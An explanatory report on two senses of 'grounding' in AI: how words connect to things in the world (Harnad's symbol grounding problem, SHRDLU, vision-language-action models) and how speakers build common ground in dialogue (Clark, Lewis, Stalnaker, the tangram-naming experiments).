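# Two meanings of "grounding" in AI: connecting words to the world and building common ground in dialogue

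## What does "grounding" mean in AI?

In artificial intelligence, "grounding" has two main meanings. It can mean the connection between a word, or a state inside a machine, and the thing in the world it stands for. It can also mean the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other. A machine can do well at one and badly at the other, but researchers often conflate them.

Suppose a household robot can recognise every mug in the kitchen. Its owner asks for "the blue mug", which is what she has always called a greenish one. The robot's software classes that mug as green, so the robot brings her a navy one. It can find either mug, but it has no record of how she talks and didn't check which one she meant.

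Now suppose the same woman is moving house and asks a text chatbot to write her a packing list, with the blue mug in the hand luggage. The chatbot has no camera and has never detected a mug of any colour, but earlier in the conversation she mentioned several mugs and where each came from. The chatbot asks, "The one you bought in Lisbon?" She says yes, and the list names the right mug.

Some would dispute this account of the chatbot. A philosopher may doubt that its word "mug" stands for anything, except to the woman who reads it. A dialogue researcher may wonder whether its question checked anything or was merely the kind of sentence that tends to follow a message like hers. *Frame of Reference* (2026), a paper on how dialogue systems represent what speakers have established, similarly leaves open whether language models, the text-predicting networks behind most current chatbots, create only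 an "illusion of grounding" when they acknowledge what a user has told them. Still, the robot and the chatbot have different shortcomings, since a better camera would not have told the robot what its owner calls her mug, and asking questions more consistently would not put the chatbot in contact with any actual mugs.

### Two definitions and where they came from

The *referent* of a word is the thing, property or event it picks out. The referent of "Paris" is a city, and the referent of "the blue mug" in that kitchen is one greenish mug. *Semantic grounding* is whatever connects a word or an internal representation to its referent. An internal representation is a state inside a system, such as a pattern of activity in a neural network, that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. Many authors call semantic grounding "symbol grounding"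 or "referential grounding". The definition is deliberately broad because people disagree about what makes the connection. Candidates include a camera and the long history of other people using the word for the thing.

*Communicative grounding* is the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. Clark and Schaefer, in *Contributing to Discourse*, require only understanding "well enough for current purposes", so the standard varies. A listener can miss half of a piece of gossip, but not half of a telephone number. Grounding produces *common ground*, the information that the participants in a conversation believe they share. In an example from Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Alan mentions "my dogs" to Barbara and means his feet. They have to reach a shared belief that he is talking about his feet, and being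 good at recognising dogs will not help Barbara do that.

The two meanings came from different fields. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything in themselves when the program can explain them only with other symbols. The program is like someone trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The conversational meaning is slightly older. Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, developed it with colleagues during the 1980s, and Clark and Brennan's chapter cites four papers on it from 1986 to 1989. Computer scientists soon adopted it. Traum (1991), in *Towards A Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation*, objected that many AI planning systems treated an utterance as common knowledge between speaker and listener merely because the listener was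 there to hear it.

Two research communities each had a different "grounding problem". Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, illustrates hers with two men, Don and Michael, who arrange by email to meet at a restaurant. If Don gets no reply, he may telephone, because he cannot count the plan as settled between them until he hears back. Both men know what a restaurant is, so Harnad's problem does not arise.

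The word "grounding" still has both meanings. Researchers in language processing came to use it for any link between text and data or images, as Chandu, Bisk and Black found in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021), while cognitive scientists kept it for what two speakers need to establish between them. Both meanings appear in robotics, because a robot has to find an object and also work out which object the person meant. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) criticizes large language models for often running without live contact with their physical surroundings and for having no mechanism to maintain common ground over time.

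### Five senses of the word

Two meanings are enough for the mug example, but the literature contains more. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, sorted the uses they found into five. The two philosophers' paper circulated as a preprint for almost three years before the journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), came out. (Metaphysicians have a further use, in which one fact grounds another by making it the case; it is unrelated to any of these.)

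*Referential grounding*, another name for semantic grounding, connects a representation to something in the world. The word "Paris" refers to Paris, and arguably so does a map of Paris, since either can give you information about the actual city.

*Sensorimotor grounding* links a word to a system's own perceptions and movements. A person with this grounding for "football" links the word to the movement of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a foot striking the ball. The preprint's definition covers only links between representations inside the same system. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) reports a wider definition from the later version, which also includes direct contact between the world and a system's sensors. The mug-fetching robot clearly meets the wider definition, but it meets the preprint's only if its software links the word "mug" to stored images or grasping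 routines, as it presumably does.

Words can also be linked to other words. Someone who learns that bachelors are unmarried males understands a new word through two familiar ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this *relational grounding*. Language models have plenty of it, since most of what they learn from text is which words occur together.

*Communicative grounding* means building common ground in conversation. Listeners do this when they ask a speaker to repeat a garbled sentence, and also when they silently work out what the speaker takes for granted. For example, a speaker who says "the blue mug" normally takes for granted that there is such a mug and that the listener can tell which one it is.

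The last kind is *epistemic grounding*, which connects language to a store of information. The classic example is MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that searched a base of rules and facts about blood infections to suggest a diagnosis and treatment. A chatbot that looks up documents before answering does something similar, and this is usually what companies mean when they advertise "grounded" answers.

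Of the five, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding can settle whether a machine's states mean anything independently of human readers. They argue by elimination. Sensorimotor grounding ties a word to an image or a movement, relational grounding ties it to more words, communicative grounding to what another speaker has in mind, and epistemic grounding to an entry in a database. In each case one can ask how the image, the other words, the speaker's thought or the entry came to be about anything, and one is back where one started. (They make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit.)

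The argument works best against sensorimotor grounding in the narrow sense. If the term includes direct contact between sensors and the world, the objection must instead be that contact alone is not enough for representation. Coelho Mollo and Millière make roughly this objection in a post about *The Vector Grounding Problem* on the philosophy site Brains Blog. In their view, a model that takes in images still needs the right learning history for its states to represent more than patterns of pixels.

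Communicative grounding still matters. Two speakers see and know different things, so the same phrase may connect to different objects for each of them, as with the robot and the two mugs. The same philosophers conclude that speakers have to work together to settle on one connection. Conversation can also create a new connection. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, keeps the two kinds of grounding apart but holds that one can act as scaffolding for the other. If someone points to a flower and says that it is a dahlia, the listener learns the word and what a dahlia looks like.

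Rhee makes the two meanings a little harder to separate. We can't see inside another person's head to find the link between a word and a thing, so we judge whether other people's words refer to things by how they behave in public, including whether they accept corrections and can keep to a topic. If that is right, some of the evidence for semantic grounding comes from conversation.

The rest of this report compares semantic grounding with communicative grounding. Sensorimotor grounding is relevant because it is one proposed way to achieve semantic grounding, and relational grounding is relevant because it is the kind that text most obviously supplies. Epistemic grounding is mostly a source of confusion.

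### Dialogue systems and language models

A *dialogue system* is a program that converses with people. Early ones ran on hand-written rules. Terry Winograd developed SHRDLU at MIT in 1968. It took typed commands about a simulated world of blocks, and Winograd's code linked words like "red" and "block" to features of the simulation. Most current dialogue systems run on a *large language model* instead, and nobody specifies the meaning of each word by hand.

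A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers ("weights") that turn an input into an output, and it is trained to predict text. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which can be whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. Each token becomes a *vector*, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a position in a space with many dimensions. The network then adjusts each vector based on the text before it, so "mug" has a different vector after a sentence about tea than after one about street crime. It uses these vectors to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

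In training, the text already exists, so an automatic procedure can compare the prediction with the token that actually followed and adjust the weights to make that token a little more probable in that context. This is repeated over hundreds of billions of words or more. One result is that words used in similar contexts, such as "mug" and "cup", get vectors that lie close together, even though the network has never perceived either object. To generate text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

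After this stage a model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet much use in conversation. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, a step called *fine-tuning*. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request, and developers use these preferences to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière list the aims as helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy. Accuracy matters most to their case for semantic grounding, because an answer is accurate only if the world is as the answer describes. Many models now also take in images and use outside tools, so the chatbot with no camera is simpler than many products on sale in 2026.

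### The question of understanding

The mug example does not settle whether the robot or the chatbot understands language. Someone who thinks understanding means being in touch with the world will favour the robot, and someone who thinks it means catching what people mean will favour the chatbot. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can achieve referential grounding even without cameras or bodies, but that this would not show that a model understands language or has a mind. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, replies that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. Kennington accepts that language models process language but suspects that the words are not meaningful to them, since no model has quenched a thirst or sat down after hours of walking.

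"Understanding" is about as ambiguous as "grounding". In Clark's tradition, a listener understands when she has grasped what the speaker meant well enough for the occasion, and the speaker judges this from outward signs. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which applies the tradition to people working with AI, mentions acknowledgements, relevant next turns and continued attention as such signs. A chatbot can produce acknowledgements and relevant replies, but most people who ask whether it understands are asking about more than that. They want to know whether semantic grounding, communicative grounding or both together give any reason to say that a dialogue system understands what it says, and whether lacking either is a reason to say it does not.

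## How could a word in a machine be connected to a thing in the world?

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) proposed that a machine could connect some of its words to things through its senses, and that its other words could get their meaning from these. He was trying to solve a problem with a particular kind of machine, which he called a symbol system.

A symbol system is a set of tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer's memory, plus explicit rules for combining them. The rules depend only on the tokens' shapes, which are arbitrary, so a programmer could replace "horse" with "qzx" throughout and the machine would run exactly as before. The tokens are symbols because a person can interpret the whole system consistently, reading some strings as names of objects and others as claims about them.

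For several decades, the prevailing theory in cognitive science held that the human mind is a system of this kind. Harnad thought this theory could not be complete. If a computer's symbols have meaning only because a person interprets them, they can't explain how that person's own thoughts have meaning, since nobody interprets those.

### The dictionary argument

Suppose you don't know any Chinese and look up the Chinese word for "zebra" in a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The entry consists of the characters for "striped" and "horse". You look those up and find more characters. Harnad calls this a merry-go-round, because you can go from symbol to symbol forever without learning what any of them means.

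Harnad gives two versions of the task. In the first, you already speak another language and are learning Chinese as a second one. This is difficult, but cryptologists have done something similar with ancient scripts, because they already had a language and knew enough about the world to guess what an ancient people was likely to write about. In the second, you have no language at all and only the dictionary to learn from. Harnad thinks this version is impossible, and much closer to the position of a symbol system. He adds in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary, a claim that now bears on models trained only on text.

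The argument depends on a distinction between *intrinsic* meaning, which a system's symbols have by themselves, and *parasitic* meaning, which they get from whoever interprets them. The sentences in a cookery book are parasitic in this sense. They tell a cook what to do, but they mean nothing to the book. Harnad took the same to be true of a computer running a symbolic program, and he cited the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument in support. (He later became wary of his own term. Writing as SH (2023), in *Vector Grounding*, a post on his blog, he said that he didn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" means, and wrote instead of what words mean *to* a system.)

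Parasitic meaning is often good enough. Harnad accepted that an automated dictionary needs nothing more, and he presented the grounding problem as one for theories of the mind rather than for AI in general. But he suspected that the lack of grounding also caused practical problems. A program of the time might answer sensible questions about a scene, then imply that a telephone vanishes when someone hangs up and leaves the room. Programmers could patch each such failure with another rule, but Harnad thought this only connected symbols to more symbols. He also thought programmers failed to notice that grounding was missing because they kept reading their own understanding into the output.

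### SHRDLU and its blocks

SHRDLU, the blocks-world program from MIT, shows how much a program can do with connections that its programmer made by hand. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) prints a long typed conversation between a person and the program, which controlled a simulated robot arm. When told to pick up a big red block, the program moved the green block on top of it to a free space, lifted the red one and printed "OK". When asked whether the table could pick up blocks, the program answered no, because its rules allowed only animate things to pick anything up.

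It could also learn new words. The person typed that a "steeple" is a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid. The program then reported that the scene contained no steeples and built one when asked.

A television screen displayed the blocks, but the program had no camera. It worked from a list of symbolic facts, such as that an object labelled B1 was a block, that B1 was red and that B2 supported B3. Winograd describes this model as a symbolic description rather than a spatial one. The word "red" therefore led to another symbol in the list.

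One could reply that nothing is missing if "block" stands for an entry in the computer's memory, since the blocks in this world are such entries and the program could find and change every one of them. But then "block" doesn't stand for a wooden block, and "red" has very little to do with colour. With a different picture on the screen, the same entries could have described crates in a warehouse, with "red" meaning "fragile".

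Defenders of symbolic AI usually said that such a program needed only the right connection to the world, which many of them thought meant plugging in cameras and other devices. Harnad replied that this underestimated the hardest part. A camera supplies an array of brightness values, and a theory of grounding has to explain how a machine gets from those values to "B1 is a block".

### From icons to zebras

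Harnad's own solution starts with people's ability to *discriminate* and *identify* what they see. Someone looking at horses discriminates by judging whether two animals look the same and how different they are, and identifies by calling an animal a horse rather than a mule or a donkey. Harnad thinks the two abilities need different internal states.

He proposes *iconic representations* for discrimination. An icon is an internal copy of the pattern that an object projects onto the sense organs, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. To compare two objects, the system in effect lays one icon over the other and measures the mismatch, which requires no information about what either object is.

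Icons can't be used to identify things, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. A horse seen from behind may look more like a mule seen from behind than like the same horse seen from the side. The system therefore needs a *categorical representation*, an icon reduced to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things they might be confused with. A few of these representations may be innate, but evolution could hardly have produced one for every category people would need, so Harnad expects the system to learn most of them.

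A neural network does the learning by receiving icons with feedback about their correct names and adjusting its weights until it can sort the examples it has received. The result is provisional, because features that separate horses from cows may stop working when donkeys are added, and the network then has to adjust again.

The system can now attach the name "horse" to the category. Harnad does not think the name means anything yet. A machine that produces "horse" whenever a horse appears has a set of labels, but it can't combine them into a statement such as "this is a horse."

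The last step is to combine words. Once the system has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way, it can acquire "zebra" from a description alone, as "horse" plus "stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could use that description to recognise one at first sight, provided that they could already recognise horses and stripes. "Zebra" gets its connection to the world from the two simpler words. Harnad thinks the rest of a language can follow by the same method, with a few logical words such as "not" and "all". According to the *Vector Grounding* post, once about 1,000 words are connected directly, definitions could supply all the others in a dictionary. Different people may start from different words.

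SHRDLU's "steeple" was also a new word defined using old ones. But its definition ends in symbols for cubes and the colour green, whereas the definition of "zebra" ends in categories that the system can detect through a sensor.

Some thinkers had long doubted that the features exist at all. Wittgenstein had argued that nothing is common to everything we call a game, and some psychologists drew a similar conclusion about categories in general. Harnad answered that nobody had yet looked properly, and that learning algorithms were too new for anyone to know what they would find. He was right on the practical point, since neural networks now sort photographs into thousands of categories. It is less clear whether they do it by finding features shared by every member of a category.

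### What engineers connected to what

Larsson (2016), in *Connecting Language, Perception and Interaction using Type Theory with Records*, builds on Harnad's proposal and works through a very small example, the word "right", as in "to the right". A camera photographs a square surface with an object on it, and a routine reduces the picture to the object's two coordinates. A *classifier*, a procedure for sorting inputs into categories, multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results. If the total is above a threshold, the system classifies the object as being to the right.

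In one of Larsson's examples the weights are 0.8 and 0.01 and the threshold is 0.09. An object at (0.9, 0.1) scores

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.721,

so it is to the right. An object at (0.1, 0.1) scores 0.081 and is not. Learning changes the weights, which moves the boundary between "right" and "not right". The word "right" is thus connected to a line across a surface as one camera sees it, and the obvious measure of success is whether the classifier's verdicts agree with those of other speakers. Larsson then places the classifier inside a logical formalism, so that "right" can take part in reasoning as well as in sorting. This is the sort of hybrid that Harnad had in mind.

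Other researchers gave the machine a body. Larsson lists Deb Roy's 2005 work among earlier studies of the perceptual side of meaning, along with robots that agreed on colour words by playing a guessing game. Roy's group at MIT built Ripley, a robot arm with cameras and touch sensors that responded to spoken requests about objects on a table. An arm makes it possible to connect words to properties that a camera doesn't capture well. "Heavy", for instance, can be connected to the force on the joints when the arm lifts something. The natural test of such a robot is whether it hands over the object the person asked for.

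Vision-language models work on a much larger scale, and nobody chooses the objects in advance. Developers train them on huge collections of captioned images. In one method that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, the model learns to predict whether an image and a caption belong together in the training data. It turns both into vectors in the same space, so that the vector for "a mug on a table" lies close to the vectors for photographs of mugs on tables. The model thus connects words to pictures that people took and captioned. Testers usually score such a model by how often it picks the right caption for an image, or answers a question about an image as human annotators did, so it can score very well without doing anything to a real mug.

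One way to involve an actual mug is to attach a language model to a robot. The model turns "fetch the mug" into simpler commands, and a separate controller moves the arm. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this connects the model's words to the world, because the part that moves is separate from the part that processes language, and attaching the arm does not change the model's internal states.

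They see more promise in *vision-language-action models*, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these on images and language together with records of a robot's joint positions and movements. A single model can then turn a camera image and an instruction directly into movement. This connects the word "mug" both to how mugs look and to what the robot has to do to pick one up. Training favours internal states that help the robot achieve the right result.

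The usual measure is the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task, which is a rather rough test of grounding. If there is only one mug on the table, a robot can fetch "the blue mug" while ignoring the word "blue". A robot that finds the right mug and then drops it fails the trial, although it identified the referent correctly. Testers can separate identifying the mug from handling it by putting several mugs on the table and recording which one the robot reaches for.

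Harnad wanted a network to supply the basic names and a symbolic system to combine them. The newer models have no separate symbolic system. The network does both jobs, and nobody defines "zebra" by combining two simpler names.

### Does an internal image reach the world?

Tying a robot's word "mug" to a stored visual pattern doesn't explain what ties the pattern to mugs. This is the main objection to Harnad's solution, and Coelho Mollo and Millière raise it against sensorimotor grounding in general. Cojocariu agrees with them that only referential grounding connects words to things in the world, but thinks their own solution fails.

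Looking like a mug isn't enough to make the pattern about mugs, because a thing can resemble something it doesn't represent. A photograph of one identical twin looks just as much like the other, but we don't say that it is a photograph of both.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also support the objection with a thought experiment. Imagine an implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything a person senses and does from birth. Millions of people wear one, and engineers train a neural network on the recordings solely to predict the next few seconds. The network would link the word "football" to a rich set of sights, sounds and movements, but it would never have encountered a football. Like a language model, it would have only records of people's dealings with the world, though much more detailed ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the question of reference would still be open even for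 a system with as much sensorimotor grounding as possible.

The best reply is that Harnad meant the connection to start outside the machine, with a horse, and not to run only between two things inside it. Light from the horse forms a pattern on a sensor, and a network shaped by a long history of dealing with horses responds with a name. Harnad calls this "a purely causal connection", and he admits that an icon by itself no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. In the *Vector Grounding* post he defines grounding as an ability: "apples" is directly grounded for him if he can recognise and handle apples. Exercising that ability requires an apple, so it can't be a relation between two representations. The sensorigraph network lacks any such ability, so it is not grounded on Harnad's definition.

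This answers the objection as it stands, but it leaves a harder question about error. Suppose a mule in thick fog causes the robot to produce "horse". We want to call this a mistake. But if "horse" stands for whatever causes the robot to produce it, then it stands for mules in fog as well as horses, and the robot is right. A causal connection alone is therefore not enough for representation, because a representation has to be able to be wrong.

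Coelho Mollo and Millière deal with this by appealing to history. A state represents what learning or evolution selected it to detect, so it can be wrong when something else triggers it. Harnad's scheme arguably allows the same answer, although he doesn't give it. His network learns names from feedback, so if it has been corrected for calling mules horses, those corrections set a standard by which it is wrong to call a mule a horse again.

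The two sides are therefore closer than they sound, even though Harnad's post says that the philosophers "miss the point". They still disagree about whether the history has to run through the machine's own sensors and limbs. Harnad says it must for the starting stock of words, while Coelho Mollo and Millière say it need not. A robot that learns by acting comes nearest to satisfying both. In the *Vector Grounding* post, Harnad allows that a language model which was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it", but only if it could do more or less everything a person can do, over a lifetime, which is far more than fetching mugs reliably.

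### Why recognition counts as evidence of meaning

Most of the tests above are tests of recognition, because when someone sorts things correctly, other people can see that they have picked out the word's referent. Larsson observes that if someone can't tell gloves from mittens, most of us would say they don't fully know what "glove" means. Similarly, if you ask a friend for pictures of dogs chasing cats and he brings you lions chasing zebras, you will wonder whether he understands "dog" and "cat".

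Recognition also limits how an observer can interpret a machine. If "horse" is only a token in a program, an observer can read it as "horse" or as "fragile crate", provided the rest of the interpretation fits. Once the machine applies the token to horses and not to crates, the second reading no longer fits. Harnad makes recognition part of his two tests for meaning. The machine must be a proper symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe *all* the things its symbols refer to. If it passes both, he considers the interpretation fixed by what the machine can do, though he adds that even this would not guarantee that anything means something to the machine subjectively.

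His test is far more demanding than a benchmark. A network might correctly label nearly every horse in a set of photographs by relying on the fields in the background, and then fail on a horse in a street. High accuracy on a sample is some evidence that "horse" refers to horses, but the evidence is stronger if the testers included cases that would expose such a shortcut.

Failure to recognise a word's referent is also hard to interpret. People blind from birth can know a great deal about colour without being able to recognise any. According to Harnad, they learn this from other people's descriptions, which they can understand because enough of their other words connect to things they have felt, heard and done. On his view, a speaker can use a word meaningfully without being able to recognise its referent, as long as this isn't true of their whole vocabulary.

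Gold is a more awkward case, which Harnad takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People called a shiny yellow metal "gold" before anyone could reliably tell it from fool's gold, yet "gold" was still the right word for what they were trying to pick out. Harnad treats the features they first used to identify gold as a rough approximation that later knowledge could correct. That is reasonable, but it means a word can refer to something more exactly than its users can recognise it.

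Recognition tests also need an answer key written by people. Who writes it hardly matters for horses, because nearly everyone agrees on which animals are horses, but a machine's score on a mug between blue and green depends on whose label the testers used.

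## How do two speakers build common ground?

Two people who would label a greenish mug differently can still agree to call it "the blue mug" while they talk. The agreement is useful only if each knows that the other has accepted it, and philosophers have found it hard to say what that knowledge involves.

### What speakers have to share

The philosopher David Lewis approached the problem in 1969 through coordination games. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, two players each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they name the same side. To win reliably, they need a basis for choosing that each expects the other to use. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Lewis thought that people can get such a basis from an agreement, such as one to meet somewhere, or from a convention, such as the English habit of calling dogs "dogs".

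Robert Stalnaker, also a philosopher, applied the idea to conversation in 1978. A *presupposition* is something a speaker takes for granted in saying something else. If Ann says "Even Connie has read *Ulysses*", she presupposes that other people have read it and that nobody expected Connie to. For Stalnaker, a speaker's presuppositions are whatever she takes to be common ground, and an assertion adds its content to the common ground unless someone rejects it. Lewis later pointed out that listeners usually supply a missing presupposition for themselves. Someone who had no idea that Connie was an unlikely reader of Joyce learns it from Ann's remark. (The term "common ground" seems to come from lectures by Paul Grice, who, as Stalnaker (2002) notes, used it without defining it.)

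Two people can have the same information without it being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example of Betty, who emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends the same message separately to Barney. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had addressed one email to both, her visit would be common ground between them.

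Suppose Betty sent Fred and Barney separate emails, and Fred sees Barney's email on Barney's screen. Fred now knows that Barney got her message, but Barney still doesn't know that Fred did. So if Fred asks "Shall we meet her at the station?", Barney has no particular reason to think that "her" means Betty.

To define common ground formally, let *p* be "Betty will be in town tomorrow" and let E(*p*) mean that everyone in the group accepts *p*. Then *p* is common ground if all of these are true:

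E(*p*), E(E(*p*)), E(E(E(*p*))), and so on without end.

A proposition *p* is common ground when everyone in the conversation accepts *p*, everyone accepts that everyone accepts it, and so on. Theorists disagree about whether "accepts" has to mean "believes" or only "is committed to". For two people, the second condition contains four statements, one for each person's view of each person. After Fred has seen Barney's screen, three of the four are true. The trouble comes from the false one, that Barney accepts that Fred accepts *p*.

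Charles Peirce had already described this regress at the beginning of the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Ground in Pragmatics*. The regress means the definition can't describe what goes on in people's heads, because nobody can check infinitely many statements. Stopping after four items doesn't help much, because a group of *n* people would still have *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + *n*⁴ statements to check, which is 30 for two people and 11,110 for a guide with nine tourists.

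Lewis's solution was to define common ground by the evidence for it. On his definition, *p* is common ground in a group if there is some basis *b*, such as an event or a message, that meets three conditions:

1. Everyone in the group knows of *b*.
2. *b* indicates to each of them that everyone knows of *b*.
3. *b* indicates to each of them that *p*.

Betty's joint email is a basis of this kind. Fred can see that the message also went to Barney, so he can infer that Barney accepts *p* too, and that Barney can infer the same about him. If they reason alike, Fred could continue down the infinite list for as long as he liked, but he only has to remember one email.

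Many theorists, including Stalnaker, still regard the infinite list as the correct definition. This is compatible with Lewis's account of how people manage in practice, because the list can describe what Fred and Barney *could* work out even if they actually rely on the email.

This evidence can still be misleading. Barney may not have opened the email. He could reply to say that he has, but then he wouldn't know whether Fred had read the reply. Traum's *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* cites a proof by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief if messages may get lost. Roughly, whoever sends the last message can never be sure that it arrived. People therefore have to act on their own uncertain estimates of the common ground, and Kruijff-Korbayová (2008) points out in *Grounding* that two people's estimates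 may conflict.

### Communal and personal common ground

Clark distinguishes two types of common ground by their basis. *Communal* common ground comes from belonging to the same community. Once two people each know that the other is a paediatrician, they can take a great deal of medicine for granted, even if they have never met. A tourist in London who asks a stranger "Are you from around here?" is checking for communal common ground before asking the way to the British Museum. *Personal* common ground comes from experiences people have had together, including their earlier conversations.

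The woman packing for her move relied on both. She could expect any speaker of English to know what hand luggage is, but "the one you bought in Lisbon" was clear only because she had mentioned Lisbon earlier in that conversation.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, chatbots are poor at building common ground from either shared experience or shared community. They have no biography to share, and the only community they belong to is "English speakers", so a physicist would wonder whether she could mention leptons to one. The claim about community looks too strong for current chatbots, which will discuss leptons with anyone. The claim about biography is more convincing, because a chatbot's shared past with a user consists at most of the conversations it can still access.

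### Presenting and accepting

In Stalnaker's account, an utterance counts as understood unless there is evidence to the contrary. Clark and Schaefer set out to fill the gap this leaves. Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not be listening, or may hear "She's sleeping". He may think Ann means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. In any of these cases, Ann and Bob now have different ideas of their common ground, and whatever they say next may make the difference worse.

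Clark and Schaefer hold that a speaker can't add to the common ground alone. The speaker and listener do it together, in a unit called a *contribution*, which has two phases. In the *presentation phase*, the speaker produces an utterance for the listener to consider. In the *acceptance phase*, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker registers that evidence. The contribution is complete when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, a standard that Clark and Schaefer call the *grounding criterion*.

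One of their examples comes from a collection of secretly recorded British conversations. A man asks how much time Norman gets off. The other man says "pardon", the first repeats the question, and the second answers "oh, only Friday and Monday". The presentation phase is the first attempt at the question, and the acceptance phase runs from "pardon" to "oh". Even then, the questioner can't be sure he has been understood until he hears the answer. If the answer had been "about six hundred pounds a month", he would have learned that the other man thought they were talking about money.

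By saying "Pardon", the listener also shows the questioner what sort of problem there is. Clark and Schaefer distinguish four states a listener may be in: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing but not hearing the words, hearing them but not understanding, and understanding. "Pardon" indicates the second state, so the questioner repeats the words. If the listener had said "Norman who?", the questioner would have needed to reply differently.

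When there is no such problem, the listener can show understanding in five ways, which Clark and Schaefer rank roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. *Continued attention*: the listener keeps watching the speaker and doesn't look puzzled.
2. *A relevant next turn*: the listener answers the question, or otherwise takes the conversation forward.
3. *Acknowledgement*: the listener nods or says "uh huh".
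4. *Demonstration*: the listener shows what they took the speaker to mean, for instance by paraphrasing.
5. *Verbatim display*: the listener repeats the speaker's words.

When details matter, people give stronger evidence that they have understood. Clark and Brennan report that customers calling British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70 per cent of the time.

Traum doubts the ranking. A paraphrase is usually better evidence of understanding than a repetition, because people can repeat words they haven't understood. A relevant next turn is also stronger evidence if it would make little sense without the turn before it. "Only Friday and Monday" is very good evidence, since it would be bizarre if nobody had asked a question. But if a listener says "uh huh" and the speaker carries on with the story, the listener can't tell whether the speaker heard it.

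The model could also bring back the regress. If "uh huh" is itself an utterance, the speaker must accept it, perhaps with another "uh huh", and so on. Clark and Schaefer reply that people expect each acceptance to need weaker evidence than the one before. In one recording, a speaker gives a book's identification number as "F six two". The listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener says "thanks very much". The last remark accepts the "yes" and moves the conversation on, so nobody needs to say more about the number. Clark and Schaefer found that the process rarely went beyond two or three rounds.

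### What evidence costs

Clark and Brennan expect two speakers to minimise their combined work, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. A speaker who can't immediately remember a name may therefore say "what's his name" and let the listener supply it, if that is quicker than trying to remember.

The effort each kind of evidence takes depends on the medium. On the telephone, a listener can say "okay" without stopping the speaker. In a typed conversation, an "okay" takes longer to produce, is hard to time, and may interrupt someone in the middle of a sentence. Showing continued attention takes almost no effort face to face, but an email correspondent can't show it at all. On the other hand, people can reread text, and an email writer can correct a mistake before sending it. After that, a misunderstanding takes much longer to clear up than it would in speech.

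Traum reports that more than 93 per cent of substantive turns in one set of spoken conversations about a planning problem drew some response that helped to ground them, compared with 41 per cent of messages when people solved a mystery in a text-based virtual world with a shared whiteboard. The tasks also differed, so the medium may not explain the whole gap, but something written on a whiteboard stays in view, so people have less need to acknowledge it.

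### Naming the tangrams

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) tested the theory in *Referring as a collaborative process*, using figures that have no agreed names. Two Stanford students sat on either side of an opaque screen with identical sets of twelve cards, each showing a figure made from the seven pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange her cards the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times each, with the same figures in a new order every time.

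Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth. The number of turns they took per figure fell from 3.7 to about one, and over the whole experiment only 2 per cent of the cards were in the wrong place. One director first said that a figure looked "like a person who's ice skating", with two arms stuck out in front. On the second trial the director said "the person ice skating that has two arms?", using a rising tone to invite the matcher to object. From the fourth trial on, the director called it "the ice skater".

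Matchers helped choose the names for the figures. One director described a figure as a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether this was the guy pointing to the left, and on the next trial the director called it that too. Matchers asked for more description in 36 per cent of placements on the first trial and 3 per cent on the last, because by then each pair had settled on descriptions.

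Some of this shortening happens because fewer cards remain as the matcher places them, so the director needs fewer words to pick one out. On the first trial, descriptions became shorter by about 4.6 words with each position. On the sixth trial, the drop was only 0.4 words per position, although the cards ran out at the same rate. By then the pairs had short names that worked however many cards were left.

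Practice is harder to rule out. Directors might get better at describing the figures even if nobody answered them, and the experiment had no silent matchers for comparison. But an earlier study by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could talk back.

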